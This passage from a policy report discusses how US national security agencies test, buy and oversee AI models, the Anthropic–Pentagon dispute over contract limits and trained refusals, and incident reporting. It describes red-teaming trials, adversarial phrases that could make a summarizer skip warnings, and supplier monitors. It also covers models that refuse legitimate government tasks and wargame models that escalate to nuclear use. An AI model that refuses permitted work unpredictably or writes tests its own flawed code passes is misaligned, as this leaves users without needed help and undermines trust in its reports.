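Training is also uneven. The September instruction requires software development teams to be trained on the security flaws that AI tools commonly introduce. For everyone else, the main new requirement is the national security curriculum that Trump ordered in NSPM-11. An officer who uses the summarizer would need to know about specific weaknesses, such as the model's tendency to drop qualifiers like "unconfirmed".

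The National Reconnaissance Office, the intelligence agency that operates American spy satellites, built its own set of AI chips, called the Ultra Dense Environment, to test models for tasks such as directing satellites and combining data, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. The office's director disclosed that it exists, but outsiders have no results from it.

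### A test manual without language models

The Pentagon's most detailed public rules for testing AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December. The manual covers operational testing, which judges a system under conditions close to real missions. It does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", though the Pentagon promised to update it once test procedures for them matured. It therefore covers a program trained to spot tanks in photographs but not the headquarters' summarizer or any other use of a frontier model to write text.

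The manual's method is still a useful guide to thorough testing. Developers use one set of data to train a model, another to tune it and a third, which they share with testers, to check the result. Testers also build an independent set that shares no examples with the others and that developers never see. This set must resemble real missions and include faulty inputs and unfamiliar situations.

Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it misbehaves and react in time. This would be the hardest part of testing the summarizer, because an officer who reads only the summary cannot notice a warning the model left out. Testers could give one group of officers the summaries and another the full reports, then compare their decisions.

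After a system is fielded, the manual calls for a monitoring plan, prompt detection of changes in the incoming data, and ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version. Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests. A change of model is an obvious trigger, but an unchanged model may also need testing, because something as small as a new enemy code name could confuse it.

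Some testing rules already apply to language models. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) covers software generally, and the September 2026 instruction requires components to monitor the benchmarks of every AI tool in use. But neither document explains how to grade free-form answers, which are hard to grade because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and a single word can make it wrong. The standard test methods ordered in NSPM-11 could fill this gap.

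### When AI writes the software

The September instruction also covers AI that helps to write military software. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function that is critical to security or safety. All other AI-generated code must also undergo review and security tests, but the instruction does not require a person to review it, so components could leave much of that work to automated tools.

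AI can also write the tests. The instruction requires the same scrutiny for AI-generated tests as for other code. This is sensible because a model that misunderstands a requirement may write faulty code and then a test that the code passes. Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. If investigators later find that one version of a model produced a flaw, they could use these records to trace other affected programs. The wording is less clear about whether the record must cover a model that is part of the finished product.

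Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance for the Pentagon's software teams, acknowledges that teams are deploying AI assistants and agents "at a rate that outpaces governance". It advises them to define what each agent may do before letting it act. The instruction exempts software in research or prototyping, but applies once that software goes into operational use.

### The medical red-teaming trial

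The Pentagon's best-documented public trial of language models was in military medicine. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results on January 2, 2025. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, conducted the trial with the Defense Health Agency, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reported that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three language models. The models' two possible uses were summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot.

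The participants found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities, about four per participant, according to MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*. The failure rate depends on how many prompts they entered. For example, 800 problems would be 40 percent of 2,000 prompts but 1 percent of 80,000. The participants were also looking for faults, so even the correct rate would not show how often a doctor would encounter one in an ordinary week.

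The trial was better suited to finding what kinds of mistakes the models could make. The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into datasets for checking future products. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department relies too much on pilots, many of them led by vendors. It proposes safety thresholds in purchasing, a shared store of benchmarks and repeated tests throughout a model's life.

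### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

After scandals over weapons that failed in use, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give itself and the defense secretary an independent judgment of whether weapons work. The office also wrote the AI test manual. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cited an internal review that found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

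The size of the cut depends on whether one counts people in the office or authorized civilian posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) compared the number of people in the office before the order with the number Hegseth would allow. In an August 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office, lawmakers used congressional auditors' figures for authorized civilian posts, which can include vacancies.

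| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in the office | 94 | 46 |
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapon programs on its oversight list | 265 | 173 |

The office dropped 92 programs from its list, but the number of programs per authorized civilian post still rose from about two to almost six.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order interrupted a contract with the nonprofit that managed the data. With fewer secure workspaces, they found it harder to oversee classified work.

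Staff also warned that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. The staff have an interest in a larger office, and their warning doesn't show how many weapons are faulty. But they examine the tests, and GAO independently concluded that the cuts limit how many programs the office can oversee and how closely.

They were particularly worried about the "middle tier", a fast route for prototyping and fielding that the military services could use to avoid some operational tests. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's list. AI programs may be especially likely to use fast routes, since a model can be out of date within months.

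Congress has pushed back with limited success. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, it required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By July 31, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website. The lawmakers who signed the August letter urged Hegseth to restore the staff and the reports.

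The cut probably matters more for AI inside weapons than for office chatbots, because the oversight list consists of weapon programs. It could still affect language models indirectly, because the office that promised to extend the AI manual to generative AI now has far fewer people to do it.

### What audits have found

Testing already fell short of good practice before the office's new limits took full effect. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for the Pentagon's weapon-testing policies, including that it involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and get regular feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August 2026 letter from Warren's office, the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them. These recommendations concern weapons in general, but early and repeated testing is even more important for software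 that changes every few months.

A separate 2026 GAO review examined 13 AI purchases at several agencies, including the Pentagon. Agencies had difficulty with early testing and continuous evaluation, among other things, and were not collecting lessons that could have helped later buyers.

The Pentagon's inspector general has looked more closely at AI in intelligence work, but much of that evidence is secret. The Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announces a check on unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports. Two of the five are classified and two others are about quantum technology, so the only unclassified report on AI is a November 2024 evaluation of how the Pentagon's AI office governs and buys AI.

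One of the classified reports concerns the Maven targeting software. Inspectors aimed to assess how well the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, had integrated Maven into its work and fielded it to the military, according to MeriTalk. They finished in February 2026. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* contains one recommendation, which is still listed as open. Its text is classified and there is no redacted version, so the public cannot tell what inspectors wanted changed or how serious the problem was.

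### How secrecy affects a test

Keeping test questions secret can make a test better. Models can overfit to published questions, but questions that analysts write and keep on a classified network are much less likely to end up in training data. Testers of commercial models therefore get much of the separation from training data that the Pentagon's manual requires for independent test data.

Testers with clearances can also use material from real missions. They can give an AI summarizer last month's reports, with their code names, gaps and contradictions, and compare its summaries with what analysts later learned. A university researcher without a clearance would have to invent both the reports and the later findings.

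But secrecy also leaves fewer people to do the testing. The medical trial could draw on more than 200 participants because its subject was not classified. For a program in a restricted compartment, perhaps a dozen people qualify as testers. If they all have similar training, they may all fail to ask the same unusual question.

Outside scientists cannot repeat a classified test to check the result. Another agency may not be able to either, if its staff lack access to the compartment. A scoring mistake could then go unnoticed for years, because only the people who made it are able to find it.

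Secrecy can also keep test results from the developer. If testers find that the summarizer confuses two towns with similar names, the developer needs a description of the problem to look for the cause and correct the next version. But the town names may reveal where the military is operating. Officials could prepare an unclassified example that causes the same error, much as NNSA's specialists turned nuclear secrets into a list of warning signs, but this takes time from the same small group of cleared experts.

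Slow approvals also leave agencies with old versions. If testers finish in March, the developer releases a better model in May and officials approve the original in June, the agency receives a model that is already out of date. It can keep the version whose faults it knows or start testing the new one. The White House wants staff to have the most advanced models "without delay", which will tempt officials to treat the new version as a minor update and rely on test results from the old one.

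### What a clean test can prove

The headquarters in the earlier example will accept at most one missed warning in 1,000 summaries. Its testers run 300 reports through the model and find no misses, but this result is too weak to show that the model meets the requirement.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean test. This rate, called the 95 percent upper bound, is close to 3/*n*, or about 1 percent for 300 trials. The model's true failure rate may be much lower, but 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses would still be consistent with the result.

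| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 10 |

The headquarters would need about 3,000 clean trials. At five minutes per summary, a cleared analyst would need 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work, to check them all. A single miss would raise the number of trials to about 4,700. The headquarters would also have to repeat the testing for each new model, because clean results from the old version don't guarantee that the new one will perform as well.

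The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. For example, all 300 test reports might be in clear English, while one report in ten on the real network is a rough machine translation. If the model misses 20 percent of the warnings in those translations and none elsewhere, its overall failure rate is 2 percent, twice the calculated bound. More tests in clear English would push the bound even further below the real rate.

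Repeated questions cause a similar problem. Testers might turn 30 reports into 300 trials by rewording each one ten times. If the model treats all ten wordings alike, the testers have learned about as much as they would from 30 trials, and the bound is closer to 10 percent. If careless graders notice only half of the misses, the bound for 300 apparently clean trials also rises, from 1 percent to 2 percent.

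Testing a model on a sample of ordinary reports cannot show how often it will fail when an enemy is trying to exploit it. An enemy who discovers a phrase that makes the model skip the next paragraph will use it every time. Red-teaming is a better way to look for such weaknesses, but it cannot give a failure rate either.

Access to real reports therefore helps with one half of the problem, but the shortage of cleared testers makes the other half worse. A shared test range could ease the shortage. The Trump administration proposed an "AI and Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" at the Pentagon in July 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025). The AI test range in NSPM-11 is similar but covers national security agencies as a whole. It depends on funding from Congress, and the memorandum does not require officials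 to publish their plan for it.

With a shared range, testers could store thousands of graded missions and test every new version of a model on them in days. They would have to keep adding new missions, or agencies would choose models that happened to do well on the old ones. The range would also need rules on who may see which results, since an agency could otherwise still buy a model without learning that another agency had rejected it.

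### Crisis simulations in the open

Researchers without security clearances can test some military uses of language models with invented crises. For the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts and asked them to choose among possible responses. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models' advice also varied by country and was often less aggressive for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

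In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested models over whole games rather than single decisions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose to give in to its opponent. By the 3/*n* rule, however, seeing no surrender in 21 games is consistent with surrender in up to about 14 percent of games, even under the same conditions.

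Open studies of this kind are good at comparing models. Researchers without a security clearance can change one detail, such as a deadline or the name of a country, and see whether the advice changes. They can also repeat the experiment when a new model comes out. If a model recommends a strike when a crisis is worded one way and negotiations when it is worded another, a headquarters has reason to distrust it.

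The percentages are much harder to apply to a real command. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, while a military planning tool would normally advise officers, who might ignore it. A model may also behave differently when a scenario reads like a game. The version on a classified network may have different instructions from the public one, refuse different requests, and work with real intelligence.

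Agencies could narrow this gap by running a published simulation on their classified version of the model before moving on to real plans. They could release the score from that simulation without revealing any plans. If it matched the public model's score, outsiders would have some reason to think that open studies apply to the version the military uses.

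## Contract limits and what AI suppliers can see or stop

The company that built a model may have ruled out some uses before an agency tests it. Companies that sell AI to the public ban certain uses, watch for violations and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two such bans in its military contracts. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. One federal court struck down the first label, and another upheld the second.

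### What a supplier can control

A supplier can limit how a customer uses its model through the contract, the model's training and day-to-day control of the service, but it loses most of that day-to-day control on a classified network. The last column of the table relies mainly on court records about Anthropic, and other suppliers may have different arrangements.

| Control | Ordinary commercial service | Classified network |
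|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | The company bans certain uses and can look for violations | The terms still bind the customer, but the company cannot see whether it complies |
| Trained refusals | The model declines certain requests | They still work, because they are part of the model |
| Filters | Separate software detects harmful activity and can block it | Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read |
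| Cleared staff | Not needed | They can help only where the agency lets them in |
| Updates | The company can replace the model when it likes | The company can offer a new version, which the agency tests first |
| Withdrawal | The company can close an account | The company cannot switch off the copy, but can decline to supply the next one |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual, because the company had no technical way to enforce it. If an officer broke the policy, Anthropic would have to learn of it from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press.

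Of the limits a supplier can set, refusals trained into the model are the most likely to hold once an agency is using it. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes two kinds. Anthropic has blocked Claude from specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution" of general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm. Refusals based on general principles are harder to predict than contract terms, which lawyers can read and argue over in advance. A model might translate one intercepted message about a poison and refuse a similar one the next day.

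Employees with security clearances could in theory help a supplier regain some view of how its AI is used. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, but in the Pentagon's evaluations of Claude it only responded to feedback and requests. An engineer inside a secure facility would still have to have a "need to know" for each project, and could not tell uncleared colleagues about any misuse there.

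### The any-lawful-use clause

The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's limits for almost a year. The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of Claude in weapons that attack without human control.

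In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, ordering that each include "any lawful use" language. Under such a clause, the supplier lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows and gives up the right to add its own bans.

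An any-lawful-use clause can change which uses are allowed when the law is permissive, but it does not make any unlawful use legal. Suppose the Pentagon wanted Claude to pick targets for a drone without an operator's approval. Directive 3000.09 would allow this after testing and senior review, so the clause would allow it too. Anthropic's term would have forbidden it even if every reviewer had approved.

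Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

### How the talks failed

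Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to early March 2026. Lin, the San Francisco judge, later called the private talks consistently respectful. But two episodes added to the Pentagon's distrust.

Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told officials toKeep in mind that any exception to one of its limits would require calling the company in real time. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic may have meant its offer of exceptions as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier during an attack.

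In the other episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the case record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion on the blog Bot Mutiny. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The record in San Francisco does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or morality.

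Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's policy head said, and the government did not dispute, that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was essential.

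Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

The formal paperwork came afterward. Michael completed a four-page risk memo on March 2 and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

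The orders also affected safety work. The National Nuclear Security Administration had helped Anthropic build its classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and it sent the company stop-work orders.

### The San Francisco rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's contractor ban and one of the two labels. Her temporary order neither forced the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from moving to other suppliers.

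On August 27, Lin issued a final ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims, without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. To win this claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

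Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. But it had told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded that accepting the clause would therefore not have protected the company, which made it harder to believe that it was punished only for refusing.

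Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing before acting and had shown no urgency that justified this. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary. The government had backed away from its claim that the company could access deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

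The Pentagon could still choose its own suppliers, but Lin objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other label during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

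On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that label by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The court accepted the Pentagon's concern that Claude might not perform when needed, because restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The only such incident that Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version.

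Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot rely forever on old ones. His argument is better than the Pentagon's original claim about deployed models, but it leaves out the Pentagon's tests of each new version. A new refusal would surprise a commander only if those tests missed it. Tests could miss a rare refusal in any supplier's model, including Claude.

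The majority also held that a supplier can pose a risk without meaning harm. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not on its reasons. The statute required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and Katsas accepted his "clean break" as an alternative to a slow inquiry into every use of Claude. A less intrusive measure might have been to keep Claude for logistics and translation while buying another model for weapons.

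The majority also rejected the other claims. Congress normally requires notice before such an exclusion, but allows officials to delay that notice for an urgent national security interest. The majority found that any mistake about urgency was harmless, because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's reasons, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration in June. On the free speech claim, it found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored more AI regulation.

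Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reported that she read the law's ban on "manipulating" a product in light of the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that "manipulate" therefore means deliberate subversion and deception, and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being designated a threat.

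### Why two laws led to two outcomes

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which grew out of concerns in Congress in 2010 about attacks through suppliers | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
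| Possible effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" a system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" a product's function |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld, 2–1 |

An American company that openly negotiates over a contract is plainly a "person" but hard to describe as an "adversary." "Manipulate" can also describe neutral acts, while "subvert" suggests hostility. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but found they did not control the case under the broader one.

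Henderson's reading of the broader law is more convincing. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading, a secretary who objects to ordinary safety training could treat it as a supply-chain risk. Future secretaries would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary, but the majority let Hegseth meet that test without looking closely at milder options. The majority can fairly answer that Congress chose the words "any person" and could have written "adversary" again.

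On free speech, both courts read Michael's memo and reached opposite conclusions about why officials had acted. The different wording does not explain this split, because both courts applied the same First Amendment. Timing cannot show whether officials were reacting to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term or to its speech, because the refusal on February 26 was also a public statement. The majority could point out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty. But the memo's complaints about the press, and Hegseth's about ideology, are direct evidence that speech mattered, and Lin's explanation accounts for them better.

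The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin considered the president's ban and the ban on all business with contractors, which reached far beyond military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

Both rulings can therefore be in effect at the same time. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's ruling, a contractor may still use Claude for unrelated business, and most other federal agencies no longer have to follow the president's ban.

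Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, by the full D.C. Circuit if necessary. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and gives an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations receive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when the legislative record described different threats. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are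 a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

### What the other suppliers accepted

The May 2026 agreements for classified networks cover OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Pentagon says they allow "lawful operational use", which is very close to the wording Anthropic refused. Individual contracts could still contain narrower promises.

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Some of those vendors' employees did have similar concerns, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic.

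OpenAI's arrangement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in his leaked memo. This layer would give OpenAI more control than Anthropic had if OpenAI's staff could see its warnings and block requests, but not if it only recorded scores that the Pentagon kept to itself.

The best evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the news site The Intercept. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a heavily redacted contract document, version "P00003", which expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal and called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded version with the same number on February 6, 2026, three weeks before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

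OpenAI denied that the phrase was in the signed contract. Its spokesperson said that the released document was an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the wording after the company rejected it.

The government lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon aide, Trevor Tiedeman, then told The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the actual contract. The Pentagon later denied that it had agreed to the wording.

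The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the files it received was labeled a draft. This supports the lawyer's first answer, but an office could easily release the wrong version. An unredacted copy of the signed contract would settle the matter. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the document is good evidence of what officials wanted.

Officials had a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals, since a model that will not discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb-disposal team. But a target for a low overall refusal rate can reward a model for helping with unlawful requests. Suppose testers enter 990 proper requests and 10 unlawful ones. A model that refuses only the unlawful requests has a refusal rate of 1 percent, while a model that helps with everything has a rate of zero. A better contract would set separate targets for proper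 and unlawful requests.

### NSPM-11 on shut-offs and terminations

In June 2026 Trump turned the lesson officials drew from the dispute into general policy. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to enforce its ban on suppliers shutting off or changing AI systems without approval.

An isolated copy of Claude already met most of this demand. The order matters more for models that agencies reach through a supplier's own service. But the known sudden losses of Anthropic's models in 2026 began with two government actions, the president's order in February and the export controls in June.

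Trained refusals are a harder case. A model that declines to help plan an attack prevents one use, and an official could call that a forbidden capability. But NSPM-11 also requires agencies to use AI lawfully, and refusing an unlawful request would help them do so. The White House did not say whether the order allows a refusal that the supplier discloses and the agency tests and accepts. It would be sensible to read the order as allowing it, because the agency would know about the limit and have approved it.

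NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". Its termination order applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The order also covers subcontractors, so a company cannot avoid it by selling through a larger contractor. Agencies may end a contract for default, on the grounds that the supplier failed to perform, or simply for the government's convenience.

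An agency head can grant an exception of up to one year for a relationship that national security requires, for example to test a model or share intelligence about threats. The agency must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but doesn't have to tell the public or Congress. An agency could therefore bar a company from military work and still quietly test its newest model.

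The White House did not define a "pattern of conduct" or give companies a right to respond. In its advice to contractors, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements, which could make the standard clearer. In principle, the termination order also protects the public, because the policies include a ban on unlawful surveillance. To use the order this way, however, an agency would have to punish a supplier for helping the government break the law, which seems much less likely than punishing one for refusing to help.

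### The case for government control

The democratic argument for the any-lawful-use clause is strong. Voters elect the president, and Congress writes the laws and funds the armed forces. Anthropic's leaders, whom nobody elected, could use contract limits to shape military policy, and another company's leaders might choose worse limits. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary must balance the competing risks of AI. Amodei accepted much of this argument when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

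Different rules from different suppliers would also be hard to manage. If one model may analyze a target but not select it, and another may select it only abroad, a headquarters using both must train its staff on two sets of restrictions. Officers may not know which model a contractor's software uses. Lawfare summarized the government's fear that undisclosed guardrails, based on a company's private morality, could endanger soldiers and civilians.

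This argument is urgent because agencies need reliable tools. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. If a headquarters enters 20,000 requests a day and its model wrongly refuses one in 1,000, staff will get 20 wrongful refusals a day. Most would only annoy them, but a refusal while a missile was approaching could lead to deaths.

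An officer can see when a model refuses a task and can turn to another tool or do the work by hand, but gets no warning when a model confidently identifies a school as a barracks. Anthropic kept Claude out of autonomous weapons mainly over concerns about reliability. A supplier that knows its product fails at a task has good grounds to say so in the contract, much as an aircraft maker sets a maximum safe speed. The Pentagon could ask for the evidence, run its own tests and overrule the company if the model did well.

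### The case for supplier limits

The law may lag behind what AI can do. Suppose an agency lawfully holds travel records, public posts and commercial location data on millions of Americans. Analysts once had time to study only a few hundred people, which limited the harm even where the law did not, but a model could build a profile of everyone. If the contract allows any lawful use, the supplier has no basis in it to object, and Congress may need years to change the law.

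"Lawful" is also a less than firm limit, because on a classified program the agency's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, and outsiders may never see their reasoning. A specific ban on mass surveillance would give the supplier grounds to dispute a use even if those lawyers had approved it. But the supplier would have difficulty defining "mass surveillance" precisely enough that an analyst searching a million records for one foreign spy knows whether the search breaks the contract.

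Supporters of supplier limits also argue that a developer may be the only outsider able to notice when an agency misuses a model or the model malfunctions. The court records weaken this argument, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could hardly have noticed either problem by itself. Anthropic did know things that the Pentagon did not, because it trains the model and sees how related versions fail for civilian customers. If those customers found that Claude misread coordinates, Anthropic could warn the Pentagon about the copy on the Pentagon's network.

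A supplier can also ask questions when it hears about a particular use. The Pentagon later cited one such question, from an Anthropic executive, as a reason to distrust the company. Other companies have now seen that asking how the military uses their product can count against them, whatever the intent, so some will probably ask less.

Because of the democratic argument, suppliers should not be able to veto individual missions. But that argument is a poor reason to exclude a company that states its limits openly before the Pentagon buys, since officials can choose another supplier. The supplier also need not be the only check. A tool like Claude Gov's monitor could send its highest-risk prompts to cleared inspectors outside the chain of command, who could investigate possible misuse without showing the company any military plans or letting it block an order.

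## How AI incidents are reported and what becomes public

Suppliers cannot monitor their models on classified networks, so news of a failure has to come from the agency using the model. The United States has no single public system for reporting AI incidents in national security work. Officials must instead report a faulty or misused model through one of the older channels for hacked computers, crashed aircraft, civilian deaths and illegal spying, and the choice of channel largely determines what the public learns.

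### What counts as an incident

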